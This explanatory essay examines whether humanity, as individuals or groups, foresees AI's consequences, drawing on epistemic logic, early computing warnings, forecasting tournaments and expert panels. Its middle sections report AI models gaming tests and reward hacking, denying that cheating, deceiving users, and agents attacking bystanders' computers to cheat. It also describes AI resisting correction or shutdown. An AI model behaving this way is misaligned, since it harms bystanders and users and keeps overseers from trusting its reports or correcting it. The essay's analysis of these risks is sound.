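# Individual and Collective Foresight About AI and Unchecked Power

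## What it would mean for humanity to foresee something

Foresight is a justified expectation that a consequence may occur. Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are nearly as old as electronic computers, and they range from lost jobs to machines that pursue goals their makers never wanted. Worries about unchecked power are much older. Individual foresight, held by one person or a small team, is therefore easy to find. It is harder to tell whether humanity has collective foresight about AI, which is foresight that a group has pooled and can use to guide its joint decisions. Social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people and groups acquire knowledge together, and epistemic logic, which describes mathematically who knows what, can help study this question.

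### Two claims that can both be true

The claim that people can foresee AI's risks seems to contradict the claim that people will always miss at least one consequence of AI.

The claim that people can foresee AI's risks is compatible with the claim that something always escapes notice. Those who defend human foresight usually have particular risks in mind and can name people who saw them coming, while those who insist that something always escapes notice are talking about the complete list of consequences. If AI has a hundred serious consequences and people foresee ninety-nine of them, both claims are true. They contradict each other only if "people can foresee AI's risks" means that people foresee every one, which is a far stronger claim.

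The word "can" adds further ambiguity, because it may be possible to foresee each consequence of AI but not all of them together. A good proofreader can catch any given misprint in a long book, yet long books are still published with misprints. Similarly, even if no consequence of AI is beyond human imagination, some may go unimagined until they happen. How firmly the word "always" holds depends on an argument from probability, since a small chance of missing each consequence adds up when there are many. The claim would be true whether the missed consequence was trivial or fatal.

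### Four meanings of "we foresee it"

*Believing is said of groups in many ways* (Pettigrew, 2022) argues that sentences of the form "the group believes" have so many meanings, and mislead listeners so often, that people should stop using them. "We foresee it" has the same problem. It has at least four meanings, and each requires different evidence.

In the weakest sense, humanity foresees something when at least one person does. A dated document is enough to show this if the writer names the consequence and gives reasons for expecting it. The date shows that the prediction came in advance, and the reasons distinguish foresight from a lucky guess. Among eight billion people, someone has predicted nearly everything, and often someone else has predicted the opposite, so the reasons deserve more attention than the prediction.

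A statement that most people foresee something describes what the philosopher Christian List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, calls an aggregate attitude, which is a summary of what a group's members think according to some rule, such as a majority. Representative surveys are the natural evidence for it, but someone first has to decide whose views count. In Pettigrew's example, a sentence about what Russia believed of Rasputin in 1916 refers to Russians at large, while a sentence about what Russia believed at the Brest-Litovsk peace talks a year later refers to a few diplomats. "Humanity expects AI to be dangerous" could likewise refer to the world's adults or to the people who build the systems. Someone also has to choose a threshold, since a majority of one among some 126 million Russians would hardly show what Russia believed.

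A survey question that names a danger also introduces it to respondents, so someone who had never thought of AI-designed pathogens can tick "very worried" after reading the phrase. Open questions, which ask people to list what they expect, come closer to measuring what they had foreseen.

Common knowledge requires more than everyone knowing something. Everyone must also know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that she alone knows. Once a student says it aloud, all of them know that all of them know. An ordinary survey would miss that change, since every student would give the same answer before and after. Better evidence would be an event that people see one another witness, such as the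 signing of a treaty, or a survey that also asks respondents what they think others believe. Respondents' own views can differ greatly from the views they attribute to others. List cites a study suggesting that most white Americans in 1968 greatly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation.

Finally, "we foresee it" can mean that the expectation guides joint decisions, which only some groups can make. List, drawing on his work with the philosopher Philip Pettit, defines a group agent as a collection of people whose organization gives it beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on them through its members. Courts, companies and states plausibly qualify, unlike the people who happen to be in Times Square. Evidence of this kind of foresight has to come from conduct, such as a rule, a budget or a cancelled project, along with records showing that the group would have decided otherwise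 without the expectation. Official statements prove little, because they can contradict what the group's members believe. In a scenario from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, which Pettigrew discusses, the executives and chief scientists of the tobacco company Philip Morris all privately accept that cigarette smoke contains carcinogens, then agree to adopt the opposite as the company's view.

If a danger is common knowledge, then most people know of it, and so at least one person does. But how widely a danger is known does not determine whether that knowledge guides a group's decisions. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a hiring committee chooses a candidate whom no member ranks first, and a health agency may act against a danger that most citizens have never heard of. Conversely, an entire public can know about a danger, know that everybody knows, and still make no decision about it.

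Whether humanity can foresee anything in the decision-guiding sense depends on what sort of group it is. Bird, in *When is There a Group that Knows?*, distinguishes when individuals form a group from when that group knows something. List, in *Group knowledge and group rationality*, argues that collective belief requires an institutional structure, formal or informal. An expert panel that publishes a joint report has such a structure, but a crowd in London's Leicester Square does not. Humanity has expert panels on some subjects, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but it has no general procedure for turning eight billion opinions into a view that it endorses as a whole. On AI, the groups that can act on what they foresee are mostly states, companies and the bodies through which they make agreements. Anyone who claims that "humanity" foresees a danger in this sense should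 say which of these groups act on it.

### Why separate foresight does not add up

Suppose, generously, that no consequence of AI escapes everyone. It is tempting to conclude that somebody sees the whole picture. Write F(p, c) for "person p foresees consequence c". The generous assumption is

*for every c there is a p such that F(p, c)*

and the tempting conclusion is

*there is a p such that, for every c, F(p, c)*.

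Even if each consequence was foreseen by someone, it does not follow that one forecaster foresaw them all, just as everyone has a mother but nobody is the mother of everyone. The reverse inference is valid, because a forecaster who foresaw every consequence would have foreseen each one.

Another mistake is to treat a group as if it were one person, and to infer that "we" foresee every consequence because each one has someone who foresees it. Whether this follows depends on what "we foresee" means. If ten people each know of one danger from AI, all different, and have not yet talked, then each danger has someone who foresees it. But only one person in ten knows of any given danger, none of the dangers is common knowledge, and no one in the group knows of more than one.

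The group's distributed knowledge nevertheless covers all ten. Distributed knowledge is what a group would know if its members combined everything each of them knows. The computer scientists Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, ranked it below the other states of group knowledge:

*common knowledge ⇒ everyone knows ⇒ someone knows ⇒ distributed knowledge*

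Knowledge in this scheme has to be true, and foresight fits the scheme if it means knowing that a consequence *may* occur, which can be true even if the consequence never does. A weaker state in the ranking does not generally imply a stronger one. So if every danger has someone who foresees it, the group foresees them all in the sense of distributed knowledge, the weakest state, but not necessarily in any stronger sense.

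Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, call distributed knowledge hypothetical because a group has it if its members could combine what they know, even if they never do. They examine twelve ways of making "could" precise, which differ over whether members must put their knowledge into words, how much each may share, whether they speak in turn, and whether all of them or only one must learn the result. In the example, one meeting is enough to make the list of dangers common knowledge, if each of the ten states a danger in front of the rest and the others trust what they hear. If they instead tell one another everything in private, each learns all ten dangers but may not know what the others have learned.

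Combining what people know can also yield something new. Suppose one member of a group knows that a power company will let an AI system run its grid, and another knows that the system misreads certain rare sensor patterns. Neither has thought of a blackout, but the two facts together imply that one may happen. The group's distributed knowledge then includes a missed consequence, meaning one that nobody in the group considered in advance. Talking lets the members put the facts together, but somebody still has to draw the conclusion, because real people do not draw every conclusion that follows from what they know, as standard epistemic logic assumes they do.

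Voting can make matters worse. If the ten vote on each danger in turn, and members vote no on any danger they have never heard of, each danger loses nine to one. If they then vote on whether AI poses at least one of the ten dangers, the motion passes unanimously. The group has rejected every danger on the list while affirming that at least one is real. If members instead abstain on dangers they have never heard of, every danger passes by one vote to none.

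List describes a general version of the problem, called the discursive dilemma. In his example, three experts report on air pollution. Two judge that particle levels exceed a certain limit, two judge that such levels would significantly raise residents' risk of respiratory disease, and two judge that the risk is not significantly higher. Although each expert's judgments are consistent, the majority judgments contradict one another. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure meeting three conditions can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on propositions that are logically connected in this way. The procedure must accept every possible combination of consistent individual judgments, give all members equal weight, and settle each proposition by the same rule, using only members' opinions on that proposition.

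Groups can escape this problem by giving up one of these demands, for instance by voting on the premises and deriving the conclusion. Pettigrew imagines a hundred testers who watch a hundred safety tests on a batch of pencil sharpeners. Each tester accepts every result except one, and the exception is different for each tester, so none of them believes that the batch is safe. Pettigrew thinks it is correct to say that the group believes the batch is safe, because ninety-nine of the hundred testers accept each result. This procedure may be acceptable for pencil sharpeners, but if the ten people in the earlier example followed it, their group would declare AI free of all ten dangers even though every member knew that it was not.

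Private knowledge usually becomes available through publication, but publication does not guarantee that anyone uses it. Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, defends Bird's treatment of two imaginary scientists. Dr. Q makes a discovery and dies without publishing it, so the scientific community never knows it. Dr. N publishes in a reputable journal, and after her death everyone forgets the result. Bird holds that the community still knows it, because the result is true, accessible, and produced by a system that filters out errors and supplies findings for use. Lackey objects that a community acts through its members, none of whom is aware of the result, and concludes that the community is merely in a position to know. Povich answers with the example of an automated system that retrieves forgotten findings and feeds them into decisions about new drugs, so a result can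 influence those decisions while nobody has it in mind.

For warnings, Lackey's stricter standard seems better in ordinary cases, because a forgotten warning averts nothing until a person, or a machine like Povich's, retrieves it. Bird's account may also not extend to every community of specialists. Pharr, in *Are philosophers functionally integrated enough to socially know?*, notes that Bird's main example is the community of semiconductor physicists, and asks whether specialists in philosophy are integrated enough to qualify. The same doubt applies to the engineers, lawyers, economists and officials who study AI's dangers, since many of them never read one another's work.

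### Unchecked power

Unchecked power is power, held by people or AI systems, that no one else can effectively limit, correct or remove. A limit that exists only on paper is not effective, because a constitution restrains a ruler only if somebody can enforce it.

People could gain unchecked power if AI let them act without others' cooperation. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, and company owners have depended on their staff. Any of these people might refuse an order or leak a plan. If AI systems do the same work on command, that check disappears, even if no law changes.

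AI systems could also hold unchecked power themselves, if people could no longer correct them or switch them off. A system might resist correction or spread beyond its operators' control. Even without being hostile, it might become so necessary to hospitals, banks and armies that nobody dares to stop it.

Both forms bear on foresight because a group that overlooks a consequence can often notice the harm and repair it afterward. If people always miss at least one consequence, they depend heavily on being able to correct their mistakes, and unchecked power can take that ability away.

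### From a thought to a timely response

Responding to a danger in time takes five steps. First, somebody has to think of the consequence. Unawareness differs from giving a risk a low probability, because a person who has never thought of the risk has no estimate to revise. Second, somebody has to judge how probable the consequence is, a skill that forecasting records can partly measure.

For humanity to foresee something, people have to pool what they know. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, treat global catastrophes largely as a problem of how well groups process information scattered among their members. They observe that small, committed minorities have often identified dangers first, such as the network Clair Patterson built around the spread of lead in the environment.

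Once people have pooled their knowledge, they must act together. They may then face a collective action problem, in which each party's own best choice leads to a result that all of them like less than another available one. They must also act early enough, and short-termism makes this harder. Decision-makers are short-termist when they give distant consequences less weight than they themselves would defend on reflection.

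The chance of failure compounds across the five steps. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, given success at the earlier ones, a danger would pass all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are only illustrative, and real steps overlap, since a discussion can bring up a consequence nobody had thought of. A group can also skip the early steps by taking precautions that do not require naming the harm, such as keeping a system easy to switch off.

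## How well people have foreseen the consequences of AI

People have been good at thinking of dangers from AI but much worse at predicting when those dangers would arrive. No one yet knows whether people can judge how likely the worst ones are.

Foreseeing a danger, predicting when it will happen and estimating how likely it is are separate abilities. An engineer can have excellent reasons to warn that a dam may burst without knowing whether it will hold for one more year or fifty, and two engineers who agree about the crack can differ tenfold about the odds. The warning alone is enough for foresight, but a town choosing between evacuating tonight and rebuilding the dam over ten years also needs the date and the odds.

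### Warnings from the early decades of computing

In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, warned that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He supported this by describing how intelligent computers might learn and improve. By 2026 machines had outstripped people at many intellectual tasks, from chess to proving theorems, but they had not taken control. Turing set no deadline for that part of his prediction, so it remains unresolved.

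In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), predicted that people who build learning machines would no longer understand how the machines reach decisions. He inferred this from checkers programs that learned from the record of earlier games and, after ten to twenty hours of play, could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. He added that because machines act faster than people think, someone might understand what a machine was doing only after it had finished, when criticism could no longer help.

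A harmless example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof was about 17 million lines of code, with no paper to explain it. Two organizations behind the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day, so mathematicians knew it was correct long before anyone could have read it.

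Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months during training. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed.

Wiener also warned that a machine might pursue the goal it was given instead of the one people intended. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, it may bankrupt him with bottles he cannot sell before he realizes he should have stopped it months earlier. A machine that learned military strategy from war games might win on points but sacrifice the country if the game's rules did not match what the country wanted. Wiener therefore urged people to make sure that the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want, especially if they cannot interrupt it once it has started. He also saw a contradiction in wanting a servant who is both fully intelligent and fully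 obedient.

Wiener was more careful about dates. Some of his friends expected a machine to play chess at master level within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make such a prediction. His friends were right, since Belle, a chess machine from Bell Labs, earned a master's rating in 1983. But they were forecasting a well-defined skill that programmers were already working on and that a rating system could measure.

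The British statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes Good's conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

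By late 2026 no AI system surpassed people at everything, so the intelligence explosion that Good (1965) described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* had not occurred. Good did foresee the technology, expecting the first such machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry". The most capable AI systems of 2026 are very large artificial neural networks. Although Good saw the danger clearly, the essay opens by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

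Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made a similar prediction with new dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That period has a few years left. He also cited the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

### A list of accidents from 2016

The most precise of the successful warnings is also the most recent. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five ways in which machine learning could cause accidents, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

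- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward in a way that defeats the designer's intent. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision.
- **Failures of oversight.** People cannot check every decision, so the robot may treat a lost phone like a candy wrapper and throw it out.
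- **Unsafe exploration.** While trying out mopping strategies, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** Conditions in use differ from those in training, so habits that the robot learned in an office become dangerous in a factory.

The authors expected these problems to grow as AI systems learned more by trial and error, worked in more complex environments and acted with more autonomy. They also suggested that an agent might have to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward dangerously.

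Ten years later, reward hacking is common. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which also involved deception.

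The suggestion about sophistication also looks right. Rogero traces a progression that starts with a simulated boat that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race, and ends with AI agents that attacked other organizations' computers in July 2026, apparently to cheat on a test. Those attacks also resemble the broken vase, because the victims were bystanders. Another of Rogero's cases illustrates distributional shift. A model for spotting pneumonia on chest scans had learned to recognize hospitals with many pneumonia patients, and it performed much worse on unfamiliar scans.

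Amodei and colleagues did not fully foresee the form that reward hacking took. In their account, it happens because the designer specified the wrong objective, and their imaginary robot does not know that anyone would object. The models that METR tested showed that they understood what users wanted, and disavowed cheating when asked about it, but cheated anyway. A year later, AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Cheating also does not simply increase with ability. AISI saw no clear trend, and the studies that Rogero compares have conflicting results.

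These warnings easily count as individual foresight, but they did not prevent reward hacking. Dario Amodei, first author of the 2016 paper, went on to co-found and lead Anthropic, whose Claude models appear repeatedly in Rogero's account of cheating.

### A tournament with recorded probabilities

Successful warnings are easy to pick out in hindsight because few people reread the failed ones. A fairer test is to record many people's forecasts in advance and score all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the first results of such a test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

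From June to October 2022, the tournament's 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments had been unusually accurate. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 concerned AI's performance on well-known tests, and both groups had given low probabilities to the actual results.

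| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU (school and university exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

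One surprise would prove little, because events with a probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 times. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of error, but they are not four independent tests. All four resulted from the same rapid improvement in language models, so a forecaster who underestimated it would probably have missed on every question. *AI forecasting two years in*, a 2023 review, reports that an earlier group of forecasters had also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, with the true results at the far end of the range they had thought possible.

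Forecasters do not always underestimate technological progress, and the same participants were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

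Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median participant, or roughly at the third percentile, which suggests that forecasting skill exists. But individual participants did not beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. These methods had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison covers bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so it does not show that extending a trend would have predicted the mathematics results.

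Taking the median of everyone's forecasts, which lets opposite errors cancel, improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, and it did not beat trend extrapolation. The median could not correct the errors about AI because most participants had erred in the same direction.

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to learn whether people who forecast the near future well also hold distinctive views about threats to humanity by 2100. Its most important result was that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

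Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to use it, and nobody may be left to score a forecast of extinction if it comes true. The obvious substitute is to trust whoever has the best record on questions that have already been answered. If that record favored one side, governments would have some reason to follow it, but it favors neither the people who think a catastrophe from AI is likely nor their opponents. Neither group can therefore dismiss the other as bad forecasters.

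The result does not show that short-run skill is useless for judging long-run risk, because thirty-eight questions are a small sample and a real connection is hard to detect when participants differ little in accuracy. A more basic difficulty is that a person could be excellent at short-run forecasting and poor at judging long-run risk. Forecasting next year's hydrogen price takes a good sense of how fast things usually change, while forecasting a catastrophe from AI requires judging a situation that has no precedent. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030 and should allow a better test.

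### What a standing panel expects

Since June 2025 the same institute has regularly surveyed more than 300 experts on AI, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It repeats questions to track how opinions change.

In 2025 the panel estimated the probability that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems. The median estimate was 60%. The highest quarter of estimates were at least 81%, and the lowest quarter were 30% or less.

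It happened within about a year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and Alpöge credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. OpenAI had already released a solution to another, the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

Most experts correctly thought that AI would probably do this, and a 60% forecast is consistent with the event occurring. But they had allowed fifteen years for it, so they foresaw the event better than its date. A 60% probability spread over fifteen years as a constant yearly chance gives each year only about 6% (1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 0.06). Anyone who expected AI to keep improving would give the early years even less.

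The leaders of AI companies had predicted faster progress than the panel did, and they were not always right. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025, but no such system existed by then. Dario Amodei predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

The panel has since raised its expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's eighth survey wave, conducted in April and May 2026. Panelists rate the effect they expect AI to have on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average expert's rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from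 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rating barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

One forecast began to look too cautious while the survey was still open. METR measures the longest software tasks, judged by how long they take a human expert, that an AI model can complete with an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began on April 20. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase that experts expected by the end of the year had already happened.

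The panel's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) required a system to outperform top professionals at nearly all valuable non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

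The ninth wave, from May and June 2026, asked about harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a major harm event as one in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% probability that one would occur by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters also gave even odds that such an event, if it happened at all, would come by 2035, which works out to a chance of roughly one in three that one occurs by then. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

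The panel thought a much worse catastrophe, in which AI helps to kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, was far less likely. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

Forecasters can disagree about whether even a carefully defined event has happened. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, so someone who had correctly predicted that a government would soon intervene would have received no credit for it.

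### Why the public looks both more and less worried than experts

The American public worries less about AI than experts do by the panel's measure of major harm, but answers to other questions suggest it worries more. In the panel's eighth wave, 42.0% of the public expected AI to affect the United States positively over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. In October 2025, a Yahoo and YouGov poll found that most American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity.

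Both patterns can be real because the questions differ. Someone who expects a power failure that kills 60 people may also expect AI to cure diseases, and so can give a high probability of major harm while rating AI's overall effect as positive. Many experts seem to think this way. They expect faster progress than the public does, and therefore more benefits and more accidents.

The gap between the panel's 35% and the Yahoo and YouGov result is harder to explain. AI could not destroy humanity without killing at least 50 people, so nobody can consistently think the first more probable than the second over the same period. But Yahoo and YouGov asked about "someday", while the panel's question stopped at 2050. One person may also choose "somewhat likely" for a probability of 15% and another for 60%, whereas the panel had to give numbers. The samples differed too. The panel's members of the public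 came largely from especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute weighted their answers to match the national population.

Answers to a question about AI destroying humanity may also reflect people's general mood. Someone who distrusts AI companies can express that distrust by agreeing that AI might end the world, but is less able to do so when the question specifies a death toll, a sum of money and a year. Without the reasons behind the answers, neither result shows how much the public has foreseen.

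Experts' forecasts also depend on how a question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents who were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power gave a median answer of 5%. Others were asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI systems, and their median answer was 10%. The second question describes only one way for the outcome to happen, so it should have received the lower probability. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

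Wording changed the dates even more. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but it didn't give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they were almost seventy years apart. Researchers' forecast for all tasks had also moved thirteen years closer in one year, from 2060 to 2047.

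The first report of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel originally gave a 23% chance that AI progress would be rapid by 2030. Readers pointed out that the panel had answered a different question, and the institute corrected the text. On average, the experts expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the world most closely matched the rapid scenario. An expert who was quite certain of that share and one who was guessing could give the same answer.

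### Doubts about long-range prediction

Some scholars think efforts to forecast AI's long-run effects are largely misguided. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building useful products, which is slower, and from people and organizations changing how they work, which is slower still. They think AI may transform society, but over decades, which leaves time to notice problems and adapt.

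The mathematical results of 2026 do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, which mainly concerns how fast society puts AI's abilities to use. The results show that those abilities grew faster than most forecasters had expected, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, does not change hospital procedures. The results do weaken any argument for calm that relies on the abilities arriving slowly, and the attacks by AI agents show that some harms can occur without society first reorganizing itself.

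Narayanan and Kapoor also object to estimating the probability of extinction from AI. In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they note that insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of similar cases, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics. Forecasters of extinction have neither past cases nor an established theory, so their estimates amount to personal judgment.

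The tournament's results support them on this point, since forecasters' short-run accuracy did not show whose long-run judgment to trust. But an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. If nobody can say whether the probability is 0.1% or 10%, it is appropriate to be uncertain, and that uncertainty is no reason to assume safety.

Historians have found earlier technologies just as hard to predict. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg recounts that lawyers at Bell Labs at first did not want to patent the laser because they saw no use for light in the telephone business. Lasers later carried telephone calls around the world, after others developed suitable glass fiber. Rosenberg argues that a technology's effects depend on later inventions and on uses its makers never considered. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian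 of technology David Edgerton adds that people focus on new inventions and neglect older ones still in wide use, which distorts their picture of what technology does.

These doubts count most against forecasts of particular uses and dates. Wiener reasoned, without needing to know what products people would build, that a machine which pursues a goal quickly, and in ways its owner does not understand, may do damage if the goal is slightly wrong. Amodei and colleagues reasoned in much the same way about a hypothetical cleaning robot. Both arguments apply to any machine of that kind, so they still hold for language models, which neither Wiener in 1960 nor Amodei and colleagues in 2016 had described.

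Errors about timing can still distort judgments about danger. The panel's experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Forecasters underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, and the panel's later forecasts about mathematics and software also look too slow. If the experts are still underestimating progress, by their own reasoning the risk is higher than their overall estimates.

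## Whether at least one consequence must be missed

A consequence is missed when forecasters never think of it, and so never give it a date or a probability. Predicting it for the wrong date does not count as missing it. Some people argue that AI is bound to have at least one missed consequence, however hard people think. They are very probably right about any single company or committee, but the argument is weaker for humanity as a whole. It does not show in either case that the missed consequence will be grave.

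### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument has three premises:

1. AI will have many consequences.
2. A group has some chance of missing each one.
3. The misses are not all tied together, so catching one consequence does not guarantee catching the rest.

If all three hold, the group will almost surely miss at least one.

Suppose AI has 50 consequences and a group has a 5% chance of missing each. If the misses are independent, the group has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of catching all 50, and so about a 92% chance of missing at least one. For *n* consequences and a chance *p* of missing each, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

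Now suppose that the misses always occur together. For example, only one expert may know about the 50 consequences, with a 5% chance that she is away when the group meets. The group then has a 5% chance of missing all 50 and otherwise misses none. It still misses 2.5 consequences on average, the same as when the misses are independent, but in the independent case it usually misses between one and five.

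Real misses probably fall between these extremes. If the 50 consequences belong to ten topics of five, and the group catches or misses each topic as a whole, its chance of missing something is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Dependence between misses can also strengthen the argument. A committee that has time to examine only 48 of the 50, chosen at random, has a 4% chance of missing any given one, but it is certain to miss two.

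A long list of consequences does not by itself mean that at least one must be missed. If the chance of a miss were 5% for the first consequence, 2.5% for the next, and kept halving, the chance of missing any would stay below 10% however long the list grew. So the argument also depends on the chance of a miss not falling too quickly down the list. With AI, that chance probably rises, because later consequences depend on how people react to earlier ones.

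"Inevitably" can therefore mean "with a probability close to one, given plausible numbers". It cannot mean that a miss is logically certain, since the group has an 8% chance of catching everything even if misses are independent. It also cannot mean that some particular consequence is impossible to foresee, since the group has a 95% chance of catching any given one. Nobody can prove the argument right by naming a consequence that people are missing now, because naming it would add it to the list of foreseen consequences.

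### A company and eight billion people

The chance of a miss depends on how many people are looking. Suppose two groups each have a 5% chance of missing any given consequence, work independently and then pool their lists. The chance that both miss a given consequence is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, so the chance that they miss at least one of the 50 falls from 92% to 12%. With a third such group it falls below 1%. The argument is therefore stronger if each consequence is missed independently of the others, but weaker if people miss things independently of each other. Anyone who thinks that people will always miss something must also think that different people tend to overlook the same things.

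Humanity as a whole misses only what almost nobody is in a position to imagine. If only one person in a million would think of some consequence, about 8,000 people alive today would think of it. A new technique can have consequences that everyone misses, because few people understand it. If 1,000 specialists know a training method and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of thinking of a certain side effect, there is a 37% chance that none of them does.

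However, a company does not benefit from an idea that only a stranger has had. For the groups that make decisions about AI, the relevant figure is closer to a single team's than to humanity's.

### What counts as one consequence

The number 50 was arbitrary, as any other number would be, because the number of consequences depends on how finely one divides them. "People will lose their jobs to AI" could count as one consequence or as several hundred, one for each occupation. Someone could claim that people foresaw everything by counting "AI will do harm" as a single consequence, but a fine enough division will always include something that everybody missed, such as the day on which a particular translator in Lisbon loses a particular client.

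Dividing consequences more finely also makes the misses less independent. A person who has thought of translators losing work will soon think of interpreters. If each of the 50 consequences is split into ten that a group either foresees or misses together, there are 500 consequences, but the chance of missing at least one is still 92%.

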